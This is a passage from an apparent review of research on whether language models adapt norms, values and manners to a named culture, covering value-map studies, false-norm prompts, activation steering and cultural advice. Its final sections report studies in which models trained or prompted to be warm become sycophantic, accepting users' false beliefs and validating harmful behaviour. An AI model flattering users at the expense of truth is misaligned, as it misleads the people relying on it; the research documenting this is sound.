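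The models also did better on multiple-choice questions than in their own words when the prompt named only the country. They chose the documented behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases, but recommended it in their own words in 58% to 75%. Part of this gap reflects the format, since guessing between two options would already score 50%. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an assistant that scores well on a cultural quiz will follow the same norms in its answers.

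### Why a country's name is not enough

A model may fail to follow a named culture's norm because it never learned the norm or because it doesn't apply what it learned. For taarof, the gains from writing in Persian point to the second explanation. But the survey comparison by Eriksson and colleagues suggests that missing knowledge is also a problem, even for models released in 2026.

When asked to predict the average rating in each named society, the four models made the societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates was 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario.

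The models did much better on norms for kissing and flirting than on norms for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over conduct they consider vulgar. If so, a model will be least accurate about customs that people don't think to mention, including many rules of conversation.

Prompts in the local language helped here too, but only a little, raising the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test of 16 societies. Every model still underestimated the differences. Switching languages may help more with taarof because the custom has a name and Iranians discuss it explicitly. A language can also be too broad a cue. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same survey in Arabic and gave different ratings, but none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

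The researchers can't say whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to bring it out. They also measured judgements about behaviour, not the politeness of the models' own replies. But a model that rates two societies as nearly alike seems unlikely to vary its politeness much between them. The estimates usually understated the differences between societies, whereas critics often worry that a cultural instruction will exaggerate them into caricature.

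### Norms that are false or beside the point

A model that is given a norm may apply it where it doesn't belong. In the *NORMAD* scenes, the best models, when given the rule, correctly judged about 94% of the scenes in which someone followed it and 85% of those in which someone broke it. When the rule had nothing to do with what happened, they were right only 42% of the time, while the two students were right 98% of the time. In one such scene, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting the food. The correct answer is "neutral", but the models tended to treat the rule as relevant.

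A writing assistant with the same weakness would overuse whatever customs its prompt listed. If the prompt told it to decline offers at first, it might decline the traditional drink an employee brought to a meeting, even though Iranians would accept it. The prompt's writer can reduce this risk by stating when each custom applies.

The norm in the prompt may also be false. Arif and colleagues repeated their test with the country named but its norm reversed, so that the prompt described Thais as generally criticising others directly. The share of fitting advice fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen, each below that model's share with no cultural information.

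The false norm had overridden knowledge that was still available in the models. A language model draws on earlier parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers blocked attention to the false norm while the models wrote their replies, the share of fitting advice rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, almost exactly the same as when no norm was stated.

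Whether this is a fault depends on where the statement came from. A company may know that its Bangkok office prefers blunt feedback, whatever the Cultural Atlas reports about Thailand, and its assistant should follow the company's description. A model that accepts the same claim from a retrieved web page is harder to defend. Arif and colleagues found that training on examples with false norms raised the share of fitting advice to between 85% and 93% when the norm was false, and slightly lowered it when the norm was true. But their test counts any departure from the Cultural Atlas as an error, so a model trained this way might also resist an accurate description of an unusual workplace.

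### Filling in what the prompt leaves out

If stating a norm works better than naming a culture, a developer could have a model work out the norm before it answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, did this with two models. The first writes down the norms that apply to the user's question, and the second uses them to write the reply. They trained the first model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, on 1,290 examples from 124 countries and regions, and left the second unchanged.

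On 483 questions from a cultural test called SafeWorld, a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 mentioned at least one relevant norm in 52.4% of its replies when it answered directly. When it was given norms from the trained norm writer, the figure rose to 76.8%. The trained writer improved all 14 models Zhang and colleagues tested, and the smallest gained the most. Norms written by Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training for the task, led to a higher figure of 84.3%.

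Most of the improvement came simply from writing the norms down. When the smaller Qwen model, also without special training, wrote out the norms first and then answered using them, it reached 75.4%. It already had much of the relevant knowledge but had not used it when answering directly. Two human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found that an untrained norm writer with three examples in its prompt did about as well as the trained one. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit by adding a step to the prompt.

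The measure counts replies that mention a norm, which is a serious limitation for studying manners because a polite reply usually follows norms without mentioning them. In the paper's opening example, a user asks about sunscreen, and the additional step changes the content of the advice by making the model recommend culturally suitable clothing as well. A wrong guess about the norm would also carry over into the reply, which is worrying given how readily models accept false norms.

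Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, argue that knowing the culture is only part of the problem. Someone answering a professor's message may have to consider whether the professor already knows about a delay, who else will read the reply, and whether the deadline can move. Facts about China or Japan don't settle these points. Their system sorts the relevant details into those the user has given, those it can infer, and those still missing. It then asks the user a question only if the answer could change the reply.

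*PragAlign* compared its replies for ten situations with those of a model that simply answered and a model given a general reminder to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. Nine native Chinese speakers ranked the Chinese replies from 1 (best) to 3. The average ranks were 1.61 for *PragAlign*, 2.08 for the reminder and 2.31 for the simple answer, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

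Three native Japanese speakers ranked matching replies in Japanese and showed no reliable preference. The simple answer had the best average rank (1.87), followed by *PragAlign* (1.97). Three people are too few to show that the method fails in Japanese. The two groups agreed on the best type of reply in five of the ten situations. They agreed mostly about getting the facts and commitments right, and differed over how brief the reply should be and how much it should explain.

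## Do answers about values move toward the named culture?

When a prompt names a country, models' answers to questions about values usually move part of the way toward the answers that people in that country give. For some countries they move away instead. In the dispute over manners and values, people who want a model's values to stay fixed need to know whether naming a country is enough to change them. Supporters of steerable pluralism want the answers to change on request, so they need the new answers to reflect the named country accurately.

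### The cultural map

Most researchers take their questions from the World Values Survey, or from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine it with a similar European survey. Inglehart and Welzel used ten of these questions to map countries from survival to self-expression values on the horizontal axis and from traditional to secular values on the vertical axis. Five questions mainly determine each axis.

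| Axis | What the questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether security matters more than self-expression |
| Traditional to secular | The importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence |

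A statistical method called principal component analysis gives each answer a weight, and the weighted answers add up to a country's two coordinates. Researchers can put the same ten questions to a model, apply the same weights, and plot the model on the map. They then measure how far the model M lies from a country C:

d = √((x_M − x_C)² + (y_M − y_C)²)

If a model lies 3 units to the right of a country and 1 unit above it, the distance is about 3.2.

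These questions are about values rather than manners. The judgement that abortion is never justifiable is the same whether a model words it gently or bluntly. The question about authority comes closest to manners, but it asks whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and someone could answer no and still address the director by title.

### Answering as a citizen of another country

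Tao, Viberg and colleagues established this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) and later extended the study to models released up to May 2024. They first told five OpenAI models to answer the ten questions as "an average human being", then as an average human being born and living in a particular country or territory, repeating this for 107 of them. All the prompts were in English. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

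| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where the fit improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

When no country was named, all five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's by about a third. The change was largest for countries far from GPT-4o's default answers. Its distance from Jordan, for example, fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

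In the remaining 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country did not help or made the fit worse. GPT-4o's answers started 0.20 from Finland's, and naming Finland increased the distance to 2.43. Naming Switzerland increased it from 0.45 to 2.48. Starting so close left little room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why the distance grew by more than two units. The fit for Taiwan also got worse, from 2.40 to 3.94, so the problem also affected countries that the model did not already resemble.

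*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models with freely available weights. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced the average distance for all five. It fell from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 and from 2.82 to 2.01 for Llama 4.

The researchers also used software to write the prompt. A second model proposed many versions of the instruction, and the software kept the ones that brought answers closest to the survey in a group of training countries. The researchers then tested the best instruction on other countries. With the best combination of software and proposing model, Llama 4's average distance from the survey fell to 0.82, and three of the other models also did better than with their hand-written prompts. Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, with an average distance of 1.02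 under its best automatic prompt.

The software tuned its instructions on the same ten questions used in the test, though for different countries. The instructions might therefore improve the answers to those questions and little else. Eren and colleagues accept that a shorter distance on the map does not guarantee suitable behaviour in conversation or longer writing.

### The country's name or its language

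A company serving customers in China could name China in an English prompt, write the prompt in Chinese, or do both. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared these options across ten models and 11 languages. It used 63 questions from the World Values Survey and from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. According to the 2025 preprint, the dataset contains 332,640 responses, and first-language speakers corrected the translations.

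Asking the models for a country's perspective brought their answers closer to that country's values than prompting in its language did. Doing both worked no better than asking for the perspective in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance.

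Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern when they gave Hofstede's questionnaire to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They added up the differences between each model and country on the six dimensions and counted a total of 120 or less as at least a soft match. The table gives the six models' average distance from China, calculated from their totals.

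| Prompt | Average distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 225 |
| Chinese, no country named | 191 |
| Chinese, China named | 177 |
| English, China named | 158 |

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4.1 came within 89 of China when Luther and Brown simply wrote to it in Chinese, and GPT-4o came within 115 when they named China in English. GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models did not come within 120 under any prompt. In English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was only 68.5 from the United States, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers. Luther and Brown ran every model at a very high randomness setting to imitate the variety of a population, which may have affected the scores.

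By contrast, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that prompting in the local language instead of English improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They tested eight models and ten countries, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the country. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For China, the average across models rose from 0.812 to 0.837 with Chinese alone, to 0.836 with an English instruction to answer as a Chinese person, and to 0.859 with both.

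The disagreement may come from how the researchers asked. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had each model pick one answer, while Liu and colleagues showed it five examples of the format and had it estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. A small effect of language could change those percentages without changing which option a model picks. Language also made little difference to GPT-5, the newest model Liu and colleagues tested, once the prompt named a country. Its score for Germany was 0.913 whether the instruction to answer as a German was in English or in German.

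### The user's country and the model's answer

All these prompts asked models to play a person from the country. A system prompt is more likely to say where the user comes from, which leaves open whether the model should adopt that country's values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two kinds of prompt on four newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. They measured the gap between a model's answers and those of people in the country on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the gap grew. The prompts were written in the local language, and Egypt is a placeholder for any of the countries.

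| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when asked for a prediction, so they had learned more about a country's values than their answers reflected when they responded as one of its people. The improvements were small, with the most effective prompt reducing GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree.

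The answers also changed much more than they approached the country's own. When GPT-5.4 predicted how someone from the country would answer, its answers changed by an average of 0.261 but ended only 0.073 closer. Given only the user's country, its answers changed by 0.166 and ended 0.007 closer. That is a poor result whether a company wants the model's values to stay fixed or to adapt to the user's country, since the answers changed without becoming noticeably more local.

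The models did best on religion and much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4's answers reflected the higher than average religiosity of people in the Arabic-speaking countries, but not the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report. Its answers improved only slightly for Britain, Canada and the United States. A model that has learned only roughly how a country differs from the English-speaking world will do well where the difference is large and often discussed, and badly where it is small.

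### Reasons to doubt the measurements

A distance on the map means little if a trivial change to the question would alter it, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this is often the case. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to test three assumptions behind studies that measure such distances: that a model's cultural leanings are stable, that its leanings on a few issues predict the rest, and that prompts can reliably steer it.

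To test stability, Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 opinion questions with four-point answers, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes don't affect what a question means, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of answers from people in 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not measure how far the same changes would shift people's answers, which also depend somewhat on how a survey presents its options.

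The researchers found similar instability outside surveys. They had models compare job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, the values they seemed to prefer changed, most of all between long-term and short-term thinking. In another test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above those in others when it had to choose. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

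Khan and colleagues tested the second assumption by grouping countries by Hofstede's six dimensions and checking whether one or two dimensions would produce the same groups. The match was close to chance in both the human data and the models' answers, which is a reason to distrust short questionnaires in general.

Khan and colleagues told each model to answer as people in a given country would, and compared its answers with those of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. The ratio was 1.94 when software had improved the prompt using examples of real answers. Even the best single model had a ratio of 5.66 with the original prompt and 1.38 with the improved one. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model instructed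 to represent it.

### Averages and individuals

The comparison may be unfair to the models, because a country's figures summarise many people while a model picks one option at a time. Suppose a question has four options, scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a quarter of the people in country A choose each. A's average score is 0.5. If country B's average is 0.6, the two countries are 0.1 apart, but individual citizens of A are on average 0.33 from their own country's average. This measure would therefore rate country B as a closer match to A than a typical citizen of A.

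A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that a model answers unlike a person from the country. Averaging is less likely to explain all of the 6.14, because in the example even a model that always chose an extreme option would be only 0.5 from A's average, five times the distance between the countries. Averaging also can't easily explain the fall to 1.94, which probably came from the better prompt.

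*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) makes it possible to compare individuals, using the answers of 80 people from each of 14 countries to 31 questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people from different countries differed by 37.9 on average. Khan and colleagues' spread between countries would be 11.4 on the same scale. The questions and formulas differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but one would expect a large gap if averaging answers makes countries look more alike.

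Zhang, Xu and Zhang also gave six small models a description of each respondent, including country, age and education, and asked for that person's answers. After further training on other people's survey answers, Mistral 7B was about 30 points from the real respondents and Llama 3 8B about 32. Both were closer to the people they were imitating than people from different countries usually are to each other. So the ratio can fall below 1 when simulated individuals are compared with real ones, although training on the same survey gave these models an advantage.

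All six models improved their distance scores by learning to give nearly everyone the most popular answer. Before training, Mistral's answers for people from different countries differed by 27 points, and afterwards by only 5. One version of Gemma 2 ended with a difference of 0.5, so it hardly distinguished between countries at all. A better distance score can therefore mean that a model has moved closer to the average respondent while losing the cultural differences that the training was supposed to teach it.

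Liu and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing a model's estimated percentages with a country's actual ones. They also measured how well the average of all countries matched each country. For most countries, this average matched better than DeepSeek-R1 did when no country was named. That supports a milder version of Khan and colleagues' conclusion, but doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 would have compared if told which country to represent.

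### How much survives the doubts

*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), however, varied the order of questions, among other things, and found that models expressed fairly consistent values as long as the prompts stayed in one language. Khan and colleagues say that their own results don't make such evaluations invalid in principle, and that the assumptions may hold in narrower circumstances.

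The best evidence on which findings are robust comes from a larger repetition of the map test. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models. Every model that they could place landed on the self-expression side of the map. The general lean that Tao and colleagues reported therefore held up, but the exact positions did not. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

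noise-to-signal = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

In 42% of cases the ratio was above 1, so rewording the prompt or running it again could matter more than which model was answering. If all the models give similar answers, the denominator is small and the ratio is high even when each model is fairly steady, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the shared lean is noise.

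Models refused to answer some of the questions that best distinguish countries. Under all 30 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place the model on the map. AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride.

They also tested whether tone affects the answers by writing the system prompt in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, without naming a country or mentioning values. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5 3B barely moved. On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed the models toward self-expression and secular values, so there was no simple link between a gentler tone and more traditional answers.

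This is evidence that changing the tone of the instructions can alter the values that at least some models state. But the models replied with a number or a fixed option, and Nguyen and Ahmad did not ask them to be polite or blunt. A model might respond differently to a rule about how to word its own replies.

### Moving one value without another

It is also unclear what survey answers measure. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that matching survey statistics is the wrong test of cultural alignment. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) avoids questionnaires because a model can give a culturally suitable answer without acting on it when giving advice. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could tell opposing values apart but applied them inconsistently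 in advice, even when told to answer as someone from a particular country.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced the survey questions with dilemmas that force a choice. For example, where a survey would ask how important religion is, they describe a company that may replace religious holidays with elective ones and ask the model to support or oppose the policy. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate the dilemmas, which cover families, workplaces and the law, and selected 600 by hand. They then measured the probability that the model under test assigned to each option, which gives a result even when the model would hedge in a written answer. When they checked the dilemmas with 65 people in Vietnam, choices were reliably related to ordinary survey answers for six of the ten topics.

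They used the dilemmas to test activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal states while it runs. As a model reads text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for a dilemma followed by its secular option, and again for the same dilemma followed by its traditional option. The average difference over many dilemmas gives a direction, v. Adding some of it to the internal state h makes secular choices more likely:

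h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes toward traditional choices. The method for self-expression values is the same.

Ideally, steering a model toward secular values would leave it where it was on the other axis. Dang and colleagues measured how far it drifted with a ratio:

E = (size of the unintended movement) / (size of the intended movement)

If a model moves 1 unit toward secular values and 0.72 units along the other axis, E is 0.72. An E of 0 would mean perfect control. The researchers tried steering alone, and then steering with a prompt that described a target country (Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam) using that country's survey results.

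| Model | E, steering alone | E, steering with a country prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

All three models drifted a long way. The prompt seems to have helped Llama most, but Llama's results varied widely (standard deviation 0.19). Llama also moved little in total, which makes a ratio of two movements less reliable.

Some drift is to be expected, because more secular countries also tend to favour self-expression. Across countries, the correlation between positions on the two axes is 0.474, which can be compared only roughly with E. If both axes had the same spread, a country 1 unit more secular than average would be expected to lie 0.474 units further toward self-expression. All the models' E values were higher than that. The models may have learned a real pattern and exaggerated it, but E ignores the direction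 of the drift, so some of the drift could be in the opposite direction to the human pattern.

Because of this drift, a company may be unable to adjust one value on its own. Making a model more secular for one country could also change its answers about trust or homosexuality, which would misrepresent a country that doesn't follow the usual pattern. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61% to as low as 53%.

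These models have only three or four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and much larger models may separate the two axes more. Both axes also measure values, so E doesn't measure whether politeness and values are entangled. Researchers could adapt the method to test this by building a direction from pairs of replies that give the same answer in deferential and blunt wording, adding it to the model, and measuring how far its choices in the dilemmas move.

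## Does a change of manners change the advice?

When Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate a request for a two-day extension into Japanese, the model added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The American sender had blamed the delay only on a dashboard that a colleague had promised to update within 24 hours. The added phrase may only make the request humbler, or it may give the supervisor a new reason for the delay.

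There is a good case that the phrase changes only the tone. The researchers classed it as self-deprecation, a customary way for Japanese speakers to soften a request, along with expressions such as "although I am still inexperienced". Their prompt had asked for phrases that convey humility. The writer of the English e-mail also apologises for any inconvenience and promises to learn the dashboard's update schedule, which suggests that a more careful employee would already have known it. GPT-4.5 may have made explicit a concession that was already implied in the English.

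But "my failure to check properly", unlike "I am still inexperienced", gives a reason the report is late. The English e-mail mentions only a cause outside the employee's control, and the Japanese version adds this one, which the employee could have prevented. A supervisor could cite that admission in a performance review. OpenAI's rule for localising ChatGPT would allow the humbler tone but not the extra fact.

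Researchers could settle this by showing one group of Japanese supervisors the e-mail with the phrase and another group the e-mail without it, then asking both why the report was late and who was responsible. If both groups gave the same answers, the phrase would be changing only the e-mail's tone. Tenzer and colleagues asked their readers about appropriateness and willingness to comply, which doesn't answer the question. They also produced only one translation per prompt, so the example shows that an etiquette instruction can add an admission of fault, but not how often it does.

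### Naming a speaker or using the language

Advice has no original to check it against, so researchers have to compare what a model recommends under different prompts. Won and Hu compared answers given in English by native-speaker personas with answers written in those speakers' languages. They used 600 questions, divided equally among work, friends, relationships and family, including one about how to get a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and five smaller models with freely available weights.

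GPT-4o rated the tone of each answer and how much practical guidance it gave, such as planning steps or anticipating consequences. In a separate task, each model chose one of three actions:

- confrontation, or raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority
- redirection, or taking a less direct route such as mediation or compromise
- disengagement, or reducing contact

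The first four rows of the table give differences from the English answers in standardised units, roughly standard deviations. The other rows give the share of choices.

| Measure | English | Native-speaker persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to feelings and relationships | 0 | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Emotional expressiveness | 0 | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| Positive wording | 0 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
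| Practical guidance | 0 | −0.98 | −0.54 |
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The persona made the answers sound more positive but less attentive to the people involved, and left them with much less practical guidance. Using the language had a smaller effect on tone and guidance but a larger one on the recommended action. It lowered the rate of confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the persona. Won and Hu mark the persona's 1.8-point drop as statistically reliable in a chart but not in the matching table.

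The persona's average effect is small because larger changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The next table shows its effect on one aspect of tone and on the rate of confrontation, which was 34.1% in English.

| Languages | Attention to feelings, persona | Confrontation, persona | Confrontation, native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | −0.55 | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | −0.54 | 31.5% | 27.5% |
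| German, Dutch, Swedish | −0.60 | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | −0.66 | 33.4% | 30.7% |

Personas for East Asian and Germanic languages reduced the model's attention to feelings by nearly the same amount. But the East Asian personas made the model less likely to recommend confrontation, while the Germanic ones made it more likely to. The reduced attention to feelings therefore can't explain the change in the recommendation.

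Tone and advice also changed by very different amounts within individual models. GPT-4o's answers became much less attentive under the persona (−0.89), but it recommended confrontation almost as often, 37.1% of the time against 39.1% when it answered questions translated into another language and back into English. Claude Opus 4.6 became less tentative when it used the other languages, but its attentiveness changed much less than GPT-4o's (−0.14). It recommended confrontation far less often, with the rate falling from 38.4% to 19.3%, the largest drop of any model.

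The models chose an action without first writing any advice, so the tone of their written advice can't have caused the choice. Most of the drop also appeared when the models read the question in another language but were told to answer in English, where they chose confrontation 30.1% of the time. Poor translation of the questions probably doesn't explain the drop, because the rate was 35.4% for questions translated into another language and back. The language of the question seems to have affected how the models judged the situation.

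The main pattern held up under several checks. Won and Hu tried three wordings of the persona on a smaller set of questions, and all three led to more confrontation than the language did. When they kept only the best translations, the direction of the difference also stayed the same in all twelve languages, though only 23% of the Japanese questions passed that filter.

None of this shows which advice is better for a Korean user. The lower rate of confrontation in Korean could reflect Korean norms or a stereotype of them, and there are no answers from Korean speakers to compare it with. The dilemmas also come from an English-language forum and may be less typical elsewhere.

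The experiment also does not show what effect an instruction about manners would have. A persona specifies the speaker, but the model must infer which norms, if any, that speaker would follow when writing in English. For example, a Korean writing to an English-speaking stranger might well adopt English manners.

Advice about other people raises a further difficulty, because it is often advice about manners. "Raise it with him directly", for example, is advice on how polite to be to a boyfriend. If a prompt says that people in a culture avoid direct criticism, a model could soften its own remarks to the user, or it could advise the user not to criticise the boyfriend openly. Both responses follow the same norm, but the second would change the substance of the advice rather than the model's manners.

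### What a warmer tone does to accuracy

An experiment that left culture out provides stronger evidence about tone itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They checked this by comparing a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Then they fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the warmer replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen 32B.

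The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling, deferred to the model or stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
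|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned from human writing that people who use warm language also tend to avoid contradicting each other. Training a model to use warm language could then also make it less willing to contradict people, and deferential language may be associated with similar habits.

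To check whether fine-tuning itself had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model on one test. A company that relied on those tests would probably miss the change.

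A company is more likely to change a model's manners with a system prompt than with training, so the most relevant part of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) is the one that used a system prompt. The prompt, reproduced in an earlier version of the paper, instructs the model to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, validation of feelings and an informal style. It ends with the reminder to "focus on transforming only your communication style".

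The prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training. But when users stated false beliefs, it lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B, even though the instruction was to change only their style.

A defender of adapting manners could object that the prompt wasn't only about style. Reassuring a worried user involves telling them that things are likely to be all right, which may be false, whereas a model can use surnames and titles without making any such claim. Warmth also differs from deference. A friend's informality is closer to what Brown and Levinson call positive politeness, while the formality of a Japanese e-mail expresses social distance. The results show that a change of manner can affect factual answers, but not which cultural manners would do so.

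If the results for the cold models carry over to system prompts, telling a model to be blunt, drop reassurance and get to the point shouldn't make it less accurate. The results don't show whether its advice would change, because most of the questions tested facts instead of asking what someone should do. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal advice.

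### Protecting the user's face

Sycophancy is excessive agreement and flattery, such as agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) use face to define a broader kind, which they call social sycophancy. A model protects a user's positive face too much if it approves of harmful behaviour, and their negative face too much if it avoids correcting or directing them when they need it. This definition covers personal advice, where there may be no correct answer to compare with the reply.

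*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of this work, separates wording from content. It compares eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies written by people.

| Behaviour | Type | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user | Wording | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | Wording | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | Content | 53% | 17% |
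| Accepts the user's assumptions | Content | 90% | 60% |

A reply that suggests only ways of coping might tell someone to take deep breaths when it would be better to advise them to leave a harmful relationship. The models therefore protected face in both what they said and how they said it. The division between the two isn't perfect, since telling users that their anxiety is understandable also judges their situation. The figures also don't show that soft wording produces soft advice, because training could have encouraged each independently.

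The newer version of the benchmark gives some evidence that manners and the substance of advice can vary separately. Of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, GPT-5 used indirect language least often in reply to the general advice requests. But on a separate set of statements containing doubtful assumptions, it accepted the assumptions most often. In the human replies, politeness correlated only weakly with reassurance (0.27) and indirect language (0.25), and polite replies were slightly less likely to accept the user's assumptions (a correlation of −0.25).

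A training experiment in the same work comes closer to a causal test. Using preference training, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B to favour direct replies wherever people had been direct. They measured each behaviour by subtracting the human rate from the model's rate:

excess = (share of model replies showing the behaviour) − (share of human replies showing it)

Before training, Llama used indirect language 73 percentage points more often than people did, and after training it used it 4 points less often. It still accepted users' assumptions more often than people did, but the gap fell from 30 points to 18. The researchers then showed it both sides of conflicts in which people had blamed only one party, with each side written as if by the user. Llama told both parties they were not at fault in 68% of the conflicts before training and 75% after.

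As the model's wording became more direct, its replies also became somewhat more challenging, but its moral verdicts did not become more consistent. The comparison is rough because the advice scores after training came from a smaller set of questions. The direct and indirect replies used for training could also have differed in content, so the training may have changed more than wording.

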